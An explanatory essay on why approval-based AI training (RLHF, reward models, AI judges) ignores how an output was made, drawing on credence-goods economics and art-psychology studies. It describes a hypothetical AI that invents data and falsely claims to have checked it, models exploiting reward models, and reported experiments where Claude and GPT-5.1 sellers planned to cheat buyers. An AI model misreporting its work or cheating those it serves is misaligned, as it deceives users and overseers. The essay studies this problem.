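# When human approval ignores how an output was made, and what that means for AI trained on approval

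## What does it mean to approve an output without regard to how it was made?

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on people's judgments of what those systems produce. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the developer adjusts the system to produce more answers of the kind raters pick. The standard form of this preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Raters normally see the finished answer and little else.

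Suppose two AI systems are asked for a report on nitrate levels in a town's wells. One opens the water authority's test records, checks each figure against the laboratory's own sheets, and writes two pages. The other opens nothing and makes up the figures, but by luck its report matches the first word for word. Both reports contain the sentence "I checked these figures against the laboratory records." A rater who sees only the text must give both reports the same score because the texts are identical. Even a chemist who tested every well would find the figures correct in both reports.

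The second system is very unlikely to be that lucky, but it could plausibly produce an identical report by copying someone else's without credit. The argument also holds if the reports differ. If the invented figures are wrong but the rater never checks figures, the two reports still get the same score.

The reports differ in their provenance, which includes an output's sources, its maker and the steps taken to produce it. The steps alone are the process. Everything the two reports state about the wells is equally true, but the sentence about checking is true in one and false in the other. This difference doesn't matter, at least this time, to a reader who cares only about these wells. It matters quite a lot to a reader who plans to order a report on the next town, because checking records will work there too and luck probably won't.

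### Three reasons for ignoring provenance

A rater may be unable to see how the system worked. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the web pages that ChatGPT read. The paper formally analyzes what a model learns from such raters. Paying them more or telling them to be strict does not help, because they need access to the record of what the system did.

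Sometimes a record of how the output was made is available, but the rater doesn't open it. For example, a report may link to twelve sources that would take an hour to read, while the rater is paid for ten minutes. Disclosing more makes this worse, if anything, because it adds to the material that goes unread. It helps to make the record quicker to check, pay raters more for checking it, or have someone check a random sample thoroughly.

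A rater may also know how the system worked and not mind. Someone who wants a limerick for a birthday card may not care whether the model wrote three drafts or one, which seems reasonable and leaves nothing to fix. But sometimes the rater is indifferent because the harm falls on someone else, such as the author whose report the system copied. Giving that rater more access or time will not change the score. A developer who wants provenance to count has to reward it by a rule that doesn't depend on the rater's taste.

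All three result in equal scores for the checked report and the invented one, so a developer who has only the scores cannot tell which remedy to use. Finding out requires an experiment, such as showing the record to half of the raters and giving some of that half time to read it.

Economists have long classified goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a shirt, before they pay, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, once they have used it. With a credence good, such as a car repair or much medical treatment, they may be unable to judge quality even afterwards, which leaves room for fraud. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies this idea to language models sold as a service, where quality or quantity is hard for the buyer to verify. A single AI report can have qualities of all three kinds. Readers can see immediately whether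 it is clear and learn by using it whether it is useful, but they may never find out whether anybody checked the laboratory sheets.

### How preference-based training works, and where the process drops out

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the first model to score highly on the reward model. Leading developers now run many rounds of this and mix in other kinds of training, but the three steps are still recognisable. The worked example below follows InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern.

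A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of questions with good answers, about 10,000 of them for InstructGPT, until it reliably replies with an answer.

**Sampled outputs.** The model then produces several answers to each prompt (four to nine in InstructGPT). Before answering, a current model may run searches, execute code and write pages of reasoning. Most of the information about this process is lost at this stage, because the developer chooses what the rater sees. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest responses. The stated aim, a sensible one, is to keep the task simple and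 the annotators focused. How a response was made matters little for a chat character, but showing raters only this much would work badly for the report on the wells.

Raters rank the answers, and the developer breaks each ranking into paired comparisons. Four answers give six pairs and nine give thirty-six. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to which answer won. The rater's reasons are also lost, even when the rater is well informed. "I chose B because A's citation looked invented" and "I chose B because it was shorter" produce the same entry in the dataset. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to beat the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong.

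**The reward model.** Nobody can afford a human verdict on each of the millions of answers a model produces in training, so the developer trains a second model to predict the verdicts. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

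$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the scores are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to about 73% if A leads by 1 point and about 95% if A leads by 3. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probability.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a single number, $r(x, y)$. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs,

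$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Even if the raters somehow knew which system had checked the records, and chose its report on the wells every time, the reward model could not learn that preference. The two reports have the same text, so they get the same score whatever the model's parameters. The difference between the scores in this expression is therefore always zero, and the loss stays at $\log 2$ (about 0.69). So informing the raters is not enough, and the reward model's input must also include the record of the process, or some trace of it.

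When the texts do differ, the reward model can reliably learn only the differences the raters were responding to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a general property of the method, in which the source of the labels determines which distinctions a reward model can learn, and the score represents whatever aspects of the response the labeller was using.

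**Optimisation.** Finally the developer has the model answer fresh prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this tends to go too far. The model drifts into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

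Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$'s probabilities for possible answers have moved from the copy's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the copy.

The penalty does not ensure that the model works honestly. If the starting model invents its sources one time in five, the penalty pulls the trained model back towards that rate rather than towards zero.

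A reward based only on the output still changes the process that produced it. The training update applies to everything the model generated on the way to the answer. For models that use tools, this usually includes the search requests and code as well as the final text, but not what the tools returned. If a run that skipped the checking gets a high score, the update makes the model more likely to skip the checking again, as well as to write similar prose.

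Some newer methods train the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. They use the same texts and the same one-word verdicts, so they recover none of the lost information.

### Which current training signals share the problem

Paid raters are now one source of reward among several. Most of the others also work from the finished output.

User votes are probably the clearest case of approval that ignores how an output was made. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart emojis that people attach to replies from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. Each of the million training examples included up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and whether a heart followed. When the team gave the predicted heart substantial weight in training, hearts in a live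 test rose by 28%. When they weighted it too heavily, the chatbot began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which illustrates how little a vote may depend on the work behind a reply. Nie and colleagues found user behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward. They relied chiefly on trained annotators, and ended up using predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuations of the chat only to select training examples.

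AI judges are language models that do the rater's job. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI one at less than a cent. Some of these judges, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes, write a critique before they score, but they critique the response rather than the work behind it. A widely used prompt for AI judges contains the user's question, the two answers, and instructions to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The judge may know more chemistry than a human rater, but it still has no way to tell the two reports on the wells apart. Checklists written for a particular prompt, known as rubrics, could in principle include provenance. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include the number of artifacts, the spread of cultures, the sense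 of intrigue and the accuracy of the writing, but none concerns where the model got its facts.

Developers also rely heavily on automatic tests of the final answer for mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first phase in which the reward for reasoning depended on whether the final answer was correct, plus a small formatting rule. Such a test is much better than a vote at catching an invented answer, since an invented answer is usually wrong. But it is no better at catching a bad method that reaches the right answer, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

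The same model's later training shows that developers can choose how much of the process each reward signal takes into account. For helpfulness, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had judged, and scored only the final summary, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning. For harmlessness, it scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It also rewarded the model for keeping that trace in one language. Neither of these last two rewards tested whether the model had done the work it reported.

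A process reward model comes closer, scoring each step of a written solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. This is called process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which tests the final answer. Process supervision requires labels for individual steps. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models of both kinds for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large training runs.

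A tool log is more reliable evidence of what a model did than its reasoning trace, because the model writes the trace itself and could write "I have now checked the laboratory sheets" there as easily as in the report. An outside system runs each search or program and inserts the result in the log, so a log with no request for the laboratory sheets is good evidence that the model never opened them. A log that does show a request is weaker evidence that the model used the sheets, since it can open a file and ignore it. Lambert describes an arrangement for training on long tasks with tools in which the whole run gets one reward at the end. The developer decides whether the grader, human or machine, gets the log or just the final message. Even a grader who has the log may not read it, since it can run to thousands of lines.

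## What do sellers do when buyers cannot judge what they were given?

Economists have studied a problem similar to the rater's for about fifty years. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) coined the term "credence goods" for purchases such as car repairs and asked how much cheating would remain in a competitive market. A model in training is somewhat like the mechanic, because its reward comes from someone who did not watch the work.

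Suppose a car won't start because it is either low on oil or has a ruined engine, and the mechanic can find out which but the owner can't. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brought the scattered theories of such markets into one framework with three kinds of cheating. Undertreatment is topping up the oil when the engine is ruined, so the owner pays for a car that still won't start. Overtreatment is replacing the engine when the car needs only oil. Overcharging is adding the oil the car needs but billing for a new engine. The owner notices only undertreatment, because after overtreatment or overcharging the car runs just as it would after an honest repair.

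The most profitable way for a mechanic to cheat depends on what the car's owner can check. Suppose the owner can't see the repair but pays only if the car runs. A dishonest mechanic will do the cheapest repair that works and bill for the most expensive one. Fitting an unnecessary engine would only add to the mechanic's costs, since the bill is the same either way. If the owner asks for the old parts back, as is commonly advised, the mechanic can't bill for an engine that was never replaced. One who makes more profit on engines than on oil then has to replace the engine to get that profit. Darby and Karni, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer read them, described both kinds of cheating and tied them to how busy the garage was. Mechanics with spare time are tempted to do unnecessary work, while those with too many customers are tempted to bill for work they never did.

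Sellers seem to cheat in practice as well as in theory. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Department of Transportation survey that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. But nobody varied what buyers in these cases could check, so the figures are little help in choosing a remedy.

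### A repair market small enough to solve

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) turned the framework into a laboratory game. In terms of the garage, the car has the serious fault with probability 0.5. A working car is worth 10 to the owner, and a broken one is worth nothing. The cheap repair costs the mechanic 2 and fixes only the minor fault, while the expensive repair costs 6 and fixes either fault. The mechanic posts a price for each repair, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. The owner then decides whether to come in, and the mechanic learns which fault the car has only after that decision. If the owner stays away, each gets 1.6.

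Honest repairs cost 4 on average and produce 10, which leaves 6 for the buyer and seller to share. They would have only 3.2 between them if they never met, so a deal can make both better off.

With no safeguards, though, a mechanic who cares only about money will always do the cheap repair and charge the expensive price, $p$. An owner who expects this also expects the car to run only half the time, so coming in is worth

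$$0.5 \times 10 - p = 5 - p$$

That beats 1.6 only if the price is 3 or less. At a price of 3 the mechanic makes $3 - 2 = 1$, less than the 1.6 from staying out. No price suits both the buyer and the mechanic, so the market should collapse.

Liability requires the mechanic to supply a repair that works. The owner is now sure of getting 10 and will pay up to 8. The mechanic does whichever repair the car needs, bills 8 every time, and makes 4 on average, while the owner keeps 2. Half of the bills are false. Economists still count this as fully efficient, because every car runs, nobody wastes an engine, and the false bills only move money from owner to mechanic.

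If the repair is verifiable, the owner can see which repair the mechanic did and pays the posted price for it. The mechanic will now do whichever repair has the larger profit margin. If the cheap repair is priced at 6 and the expensive one at 8, the margins are 4 and 2, so every car gets the cheap repair. An owner who works this out expects to lose 1 and stays away. At prices of 6 and 10, both margins are 4, so the mechanic has no reason to do the wrong repair. The owner pays 8 on average for something worth 10, and comes in. A selfish mechanic should therefore post these prices, because they give owners reason to trust that the repair will be the right one.

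Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved more generally that either safeguard is enough if customers are alike and stay with the mechanic who made the diagnosis. Their result for verifiability also assumes that a mechanic who gains nothing by cheating will be honest, and that owners know the mechanic's costs. They call the second assumption very strong. They also found that every earlier theory had assumed one safeguard or the other. A rater who sees only a finished report and never learns how it turned out has neither safeguard.

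### What happened when people played it

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play the game for real money, in groups of four sellers and four buyers, over 16 rounds. They ran sixteen conditions, covering every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with) and competition (buyers could choose among the four sellers instead of getting one at random). Buyers learned their own payoff after each round, so they always knew if a repair had failed. These are the results without reputation or competition:

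| | Neither safeguard | Liability only | Verifiability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | ruled out | 60% | ruled out |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | ruled out | ruled out |

Efficiency here is the share of possible gains from trade that the players achieved. The undertreatment rate covers buyers with the serious fault, and the overcharging rate covers buyers who needed and got the cheap repair.

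Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted. Verifiability had almost no effect by itself, and the small differences in trade and efficiency between the first and third columns are not statistically significant. This result conflicted with a 2006 suggestion by two of the three economists that asking for the replaced parts would protect customers, and they withdrew that advice in the 2011 paper.

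The market with no safeguards also did better than predicted, in that it didn't collapse. Buyers kept it going partly at their own expense, averaging 1.00 a round when they could have had 1.6 by staying out. They did learn something from bad experiences. Without liability, 57% traded again in the round after a repair that worked, but only 32% did after undertreatment.

With no safeguards, 27% of sellers supplied the right repair in every round, and with verifiability 16% did. These figures probably make the sellers look slightly better than they were, because fewer than half of the possible trades took place and only half of the buyers had the serious fault, so an average seller was tempted to undertreat just three or four times. If the 27% had all billed honestly, and traded about as often as everyone else, the overcharging rate could not have reached 88%, so some sellers must have done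 the right repair and then lied about what they had done. An AI system that writes an accurate report but falsely describes how it checked the figures would be doing much the same thing.

### Why seeing the repair did so little

Verifiability was supposed to lead sellers to set prices with equal margins on both repairs, but only about 4% of price lists did so, while about 95% gave the seller more profit on the cheap repair. The most common price list, with 38% of offers under verifiability, charged 6 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one. This looks fair because each side makes 3 on average if the seller is honest. But once a buyer has accepted the offer, the seller makes 4 on the cheap repair and only 2 on the expensive one, and many sellers chose the cheap repair for the higher profit.

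Dulleck and colleagues don't think this is the whole explanation, because equal margins also worked badly on the rare occasions when sellers used them. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller makes 2 from either repair, yet 38% of buyers with the minor fault got the expensive one. The cheap repair would have earned the buyer 6 and the seller 2, while the expensive one earned them 2 each. Some sellers apparently chose a needlessly expensive repair so that the buyer would not earn more than they did.

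This suggests why liability held up so much better. With equal margins, the seller gains nothing from cheating but also loses nothing, so an envious seller can hurt the buyer at no cost. Under liability, the seller can't undertreat, and overtreating costs the seller 4 while leaving the buyer no worse off than overcharging would, so even an envious seller has no reason to overtreat. With no safeguards, the theory already assumed that every seller would behave as badly as possible, so kind sellers could only improve on its prediction. This explanation came after the results, though Dulleck and colleagues do report a companion experiment with fixed prices in which only a minority of sellers behaved as pure profit-maximisers.

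In the market with no safeguards, reputation raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed at 56%. Buyers traded more but earned no more, and Dulleck and colleagues suspect that being able to recognise a seller made them too trusting. Each buyer knew only his own history with a seller, so public ratings may do better. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) describes a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) in which online ratings improved outcomes for customers, but giving customers the means to diagnose the problem themselves did not.

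Competition lowered prices by about two units and brought in more buyers. In the market with no safeguards, 73% of buyers now traded, but 73% of those with the serious fault got the cheap repair. Efficiency was only 13%.

The conclusion about verifiability needs some softening, because it comes from buyers who could not choose their seller. When buyers could both recognise sellers and choose among them, efficiency was 46% with verifiability and 14% without it, and undertreatment was 36% instead of 64%. Seeing the repair seems to help somewhat when a customer can go elsewhere next time. With liability, efficiency in the same conditions was 96%.

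### When the buyer never finds out

A car owner at least finds out whether the car starts. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a second group of economists uses the term credence good for purchases without even that much feedback. Their examples are process attributes, such as whether a farmer grew food organically, a fishing crew caught tuna without harming dolphins, or a power station generated electricity with low emissions. Unlike the car owner, who doesn't know what he needs, the tuna buyer knows what she wants, but eating the tuna doesn't tell her whether she got it.

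Suppose dolphin-safe fishing adds $1 to the cost of a tin of tuna, and buyers would pay $2 extra for it. A canner who prints "dolphin-safe" on the label but changes nothing at sea can charge the extra $2 without spending the $1. Once buyers realise that any canner can do this, they stop paying extra, and honest canners lose $1 on every tin. Dolphin-safe tuna then disappears from the shops, even though buyers would have paid more than the added cost.

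Verifiability would protect tuna buyers better than liability, the reverse of the result in the repair experiment. Liability produced nearly all of the benefit in that experiment, but it needs a failure that somebody can point to, and the way tuna was caught doesn't cause one. Verifiability did little for car owners because an owner who sees a new engine still doesn't know whether the car needed one. Tuna buyers already know how they want the fish to be caught, so reliable evidence about the fishing would be enough. The poor laboratory result for verifiability therefore gives little reason to expect it to fail for process attributes.

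Buyers who can't judge what they were given need someone else to supply the evidence. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention that restorers of historic cars usually photograph each step of the job, and a customer can look through the photographs in an evening. Shoppers can't review evidence like this for everything they buy, so they rely on labels. A label reveals a hidden attribute only to the extent that someone other than the seller has checked it. Organic certifiers, for example, send inspectors to farms to examine the fields and records. If the certifier is careless or corrupt, the label is unreliable, and the buyer probably won't notice.

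The outside checker can be an activist instead of a government or certifier. *Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) analyses a market in which an activist supplies information about firms. In the model, the activist can sustain an equilibrium in which some firms sell products with a given attribute and others sell products without it, even though buyers never observe the attribute before or after the purchase. The activist can also leave the market as a whole better off. This result is theoretical, and how often real activists achieve it depends on whether buyers have good reason to believe them.

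The report on the town's wells has both kinds of hidden quality. "I checked these figures against the laboratory records" describes a process attribute, and a reader with the system's log can see whether the system opened the records. But even with the log, a reader who knows nothing about water testing is in the car owner's position and can't tell whether checking those records was enough or whether the town needed fresh samples.

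### Language models behind the counter

Erlei replaced the human sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The fault probability, the value of a repair and the costs came from the 2011 game. Four sellers competed for four buyers in a single round, and a seller without customers earned nothing. In the first set of markets, the model played both buyers and sellers, and Erlei ran 40 simulations for each combination of rules and objectives. Erlei gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the total payoff of seller and buyer.

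Without liability, no model buyer approached a seller, whatever the seller's objective and whether or not buyers could verify the repair, but with liability every buyer did. The buyers' caution was largely justified, since sellers told to maximise their own payoff planned to cheat wherever the rules allowed it, and sellers with no stated objective mostly did too. Instructions to value fairness or total payoff made sellers much more honest in the market with no safeguards, but buyers couldn't see those instructions.

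People did far better at the same one-round game. About two-thirds of human buyers went to a human seller when there was no liability, and sellers overcharged in only 15 to 20% of their choices. Efficiency was 0.61 with no safeguards, 0.65 with verifiability and 0.84 with liability. Erlei measures efficiency as total income divided by the maximum possible, without subtracting what people could get by staying out, so these numbers are not comparable with the 18% and 84% from 2011. When human buyers met a Claude seller instructed to maximise its own payoff, 44% to 50% of them entered the market with no safeguards, and efficiency fell to about 0.38. The sellers' side still earned more than human sellers had, which gives a business a reason to use such a model even though the market as a whole loses.

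The equal-margin argument assumes that a seller with no reason to cheat will be honest, but one of Erlei's results contradicts this. Erlei gave some of the Claude sellers data on 300 choices by human buyers. Under verifiability, these sellers posted prices of 4 and 8, with equal margins, and 67% of buyers accepted. The sellers then chose the cheap repair for everyone, although they gained nothing by doing so.

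In the last experiment, human sellers could delegate their decisions to Claude, and most did. Some could also choose its objective. In the market with no safeguards, efficiency was 0.74 when sellers chose the objective and buyers could see the choice. It was about 0.52 when buyers couldn't see the choice, and about the same when every delegated model was instructed to maximise the seller's payoff, whether or not this was disclosed. When buyers could see the objective, the share of buyers choosing a seller whose model maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%, and the share choosing one whose model maximised the seller's payoff fell from 53% to 11%.

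That is a large effect, but the disclosures were true because the experimenter made them. Erlei points out that in an unregulated market every seller would claim good intentions, and buyers would have little reason to believe them. A one-sentence instruction is also much easier to disclose than an objective a model may have picked up in training, which nobody can read out directly.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the all-model markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, first in 600 single-round markets and then in 16-round markets. In the single-round markets with no safeguards, buyers chose only sellers with the total-payoff instruction, who set prices so low that they lost money. Buyers also misjudged what prices implied about sellers' incentives. Under verifiability, self-interested sellers posted prices of about 5 and 9, which gave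 them the same margin on either treatment and were a good deal if the seller was honest, but no buyer chose them. Every buyer instead chose sellers with no stated objective, who posted about 4 and 7, prices that made undertreatment more profitable, and planned to cheat.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all the buyers entered the market, but sellers kept cheating. In the repeated markets that Erlei and Meub compare with the 2011 data, AI sellers with no stated objective or a selfish one planned to undertreat 87 to 100% of the time, while the human sellers actually did so 36 to 73% of the time. AI sellers with either of the other two instructions planned to undertreat at most 13% of the time. Neither reputation nor verifiability had a consistent effect. With no safeguards, reputation raised a group's total income from 234 to 322 when sellers had no stated objective, but cut it from about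 244 to 155 when they were self-interested. Verifiability raised efficiency from 13% to 34% among competing humans without reputation, but lowered it from 47% to 9% for GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated objective.

Both experiments show what these models do when a prompt describes a game in which cheating pays, but not where the tendency comes from. Buyers' approval did not change either model, and neither experiment compared models with and without preference-based training. The safest conclusion is that a model's objective mattered more than the market rules, except for liability, and that a language model may be dishonest even when it has nothing to gain by cheating.

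### How far training resembles a repair market

| Repair market | Preference-based training | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The model producing the answer | A seller cheats to make money, whereas training makes rewarded behaviour more common whether or not the model intends anything |
| Buyer | The rater, or the reward model that predicts the rater's choice | A paid rater doesn't bear the cost of a bad answer |
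| Price | The reward for the answer | The seller posts prices, but a model sets none |
| Verifiability | The grader can see the record of searches and code | The record may be too long to read |
| Liability | The reward depends on a test of whether the answer works | Such tests exist for much of mathematics and code, but for few reports |
| Undertreatment | Less research or checking than the task needed | The rater may never notice |
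| Overcharging | A claim to have done checks that the model skipped | The false claim earns approval instead of money |

The missing prices matter because, in theory, verifiability depends on them. A car owner can see from a mechanic's price list what the mechanic stands to gain by cheating, and even a selfish mechanic can prove good faith by charging the same margin on every repair. A model can't make such an offer, so the developer has to set the margins. If checking the laboratory records makes a run longer and the developer penalises long runs, the checked report needs a reward high enough to offset the penalty. But a developer can't give it that higher reward without being able to tell it from the invented one.

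Buyers can also refuse to buy. When they expect cheating, they keep their 1.6 and the seller gets no sale. But a rater shown two invented reports usually has to prefer one, and that report goes into the training data as an example of good work. Theory predicts that a market with no safeguards will collapse, which would at least stop the cheating, but nothing in the rating procedure stops it.

Liability was the most successful safeguard in the laboratory, but three-quarters of the relevant bills were still false. Its nearest counterpart in training is an automatic test of the final answer, like the one DeepSeek used for reasoning tasks. If the analogy holds, models trained with such a test should produce answers that work but often give false accounts of how they reached them. This is only a prediction, and experiments with students playing for a few euros are weak evidence of how training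 will affect a model.

Many tasks have no such test, and the rater may never learn the outcome. The buyers in 2011 knew within the round whether the repair had worked, and they became much less likely to trade after a bad one. Someone rating the report on the wells spends perhaps ten minutes on it before moving to the next task. If the nitrate figures turn out to be wrong a year later, the developer will already have trained on the score. Applying liability to that report would mean sending somebody to test the wells, and either withholding the reward until the results came in or correcting it afterward.

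## When do people value how a thing was made?

The tuna example assumed that buyers would pay extra for dolphin-safe fishing even though the fish tastes the same. Raters may not care how a model produced its answer, and if they don't, showing them the record won't change their scores. Psychologists have studied whether people care how a thing was made mostly through art, because an original painting and a perfect copy look the same but sell for very different prices. They usually keep the object the same and change only what they tell people about how it was made.

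### Originals and copies

*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why people value originals above identical duplicates. The experiments tested two explanations. The first is performance, the idea that people see a painting as the end point of a unique creative act. The second is contagion, the belief that physical contact passes some of a person's essence into an object.

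Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two similar paintings of a covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and half read that the second artist had deliberately copied the first's painting. Everyone learned that only one of each painting existed, so scarcity can't explain the results. People gave the two paintings similar values when the resemblance was a coincidence, but they valued a deliberate copy especially low and its original especially high. They apparently objected to the copying rather than the resemblance.

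In the final experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, either mostly by hand or mostly with machinery. They valued the sculpture much more when it was made mostly by hand, but the method made far less difference to how they valued the furniture. *The duality of art* (Newman, 2013) also reports that contact with the artist raised an artwork's value even when the total effort was the same. People also thought an authorised reproduction by the artist's assistant was worth much less than one by the artist.

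All five experiments used hypothetical scenarios, but real spending provides some support, at least for contagion. Bidders at auctions of celebrities' belongings seem to pay more for things that a well-liked owner probably touched a lot, and an eBay buyer paid $5,300 in 2008 for a tissue that the actress Scarlett Johansson had used. But contagion is hard to apply to a chatbot's answer, since a text file has no original that anyone touched. Performance is easier to apply because it concerns what somebody did.

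Newman, Bartels and Smith (2014), in *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?*, asked instead whether a duplicate is the same object as the original. In their first study, 37 undergraduates read about a student who cast an object called a Tamble from liquid plastic, described as either a sculpture or a tool. The student or somebody else then made an exact duplicate, and the original ceased to exist. People generally accepted the duplicate tool as the same Tamble. They were less willing to accept the duplicate sculpture, but more so if the original artist had made it. Describing the object as a sculpture rather than a tool made its maker matter to these judgments, although 37 people is a small sample.

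In the second study, 303 adults read about a painting named "Dawn". The study varied whether the artist had painted it himself or instructed an assistant, whether he had designed it or used another artist's design, and whether he was proud of it or thought of it as a sell-out for a hotel lobby. In the story, mould then damaged the painting, and a gallery hired someone to duplicate it. According to *Why Artworks Are Like People*, an article about the paper in the art magazine Hyperallergic, only whether the artist had painted the original himself had a strong effect. If he had, people were more likely to deny that the duplicate was "Dawn". One wrote, "It is a copy, it has no soul." This result counts slightly against the performance explanation, because the origin of the design ought to matter to a creative act. But people were judging whether the duplicate was the same painting, and they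 might have answered differently about price.

### Does the maker need to touch it?

Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015), in *The mind in the object*, argue that people value certain objects because the maker controlled how a personal expression took shape in each one. Shaping an object by hand is only one way to have that control, so they don't consider physical contact essential. They expected this to hold when people value an object for its symbolic meaning, but not when they value it only for being useful or pretty.

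To test this, they had 196 people read about hand-blown wine glasses and rate their value from 1 to 9. The description emphasised either the glasses' shape or their durability. Participants also read either that the glasses in the series varied, as handmade ones do, or that a special technique had removed the variation. A second experiment, with 360 people, was similar but used pocket watches.

| Object and emphasis | Variation kept | Variation removed |
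|---|---|---|
| Wine glass, shape | 6.87 | 5.82 |
| Wine glass, durability | 5.97 | 6.79 |
| Watch, symbolic motif | 7.15 | 5.77 |
| Watch, decorative motif | 6.37 | 5.96 |
| Watch, accuracy | 6.81 | 6.34 |

The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. Every wine glass was hand-blown, so the word "handmade" can't explain the differences in the first two rows. Standardising the glasses lowered their value by about a point when people were thinking about shape and raised it by 0.8 points when they were thinking about durability. The gain isn't surprising, since the description promised that every standardised glass would last. A repeat with 73 students found the loss for shape but no gain for durability.

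In the next experiment, 177 people read about a series of ten glass vases, all manufactured by machine. The designs came from either a renowned designer or a "creativity algorithm", and the series had either ten different designs or one design repeated ten times. The designer's vases scored 7.33 when they differed and 6.59 when identical. The algorithm's vases scored 5.71 when they differed and 6.28 when identical. The people who read about the algorithm mostly didn't believe they could tell its designs from a human's.

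The designer never touched any of these vases, so contagion can't easily explain why hers scored higher. But the description called her renowned, so her reputation may explain some of the gap. The difference between her varied and repeated designs is also weak evidence, because it narrowly misses significance on the usual two-sided test. When Kreuzbauer and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary vases for the mass market, neither the designer nor the variety had a significant effect. Most of what people ask chatbots for is probably closer to an ordinary vase than a premium one.

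### Effort, naturalness and handmade goods

People may also care about the process because they use it to judge quality. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) gave people a poem and told them that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. People rated the poem more highly, and thought a magazine would pay more for it, when they believed it took 18 hours. With two abstract paintings, they tended to prefer whichever one had supposedly taken 26 hours instead of 4, and self-described art experts relied on effort about as much as novices did. In a third experiment, people rated a piece of medieval armour more highly when told that the smith had spent 110 hours on it instead of 15, especially if the picture was blurry. People seem to rely on effort most when they can't judge quality directly, as when they buy a credence good.

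These results have only partly replicated. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a 2023 attempt by Ziano and colleagues. The result for the paintings replicated, but the poem experiment did not replicate with one sample and gave mixed results with another. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that people drew different conclusions from the same information about effort depending on whether they were thinking of the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent.

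The hours of work in Kruger and colleagues' experiments were fictional but still influenced people. A rater who rewards effort but can't check it will reward the sentence "I checked these figures against the laboratory records" whether or not it is true.

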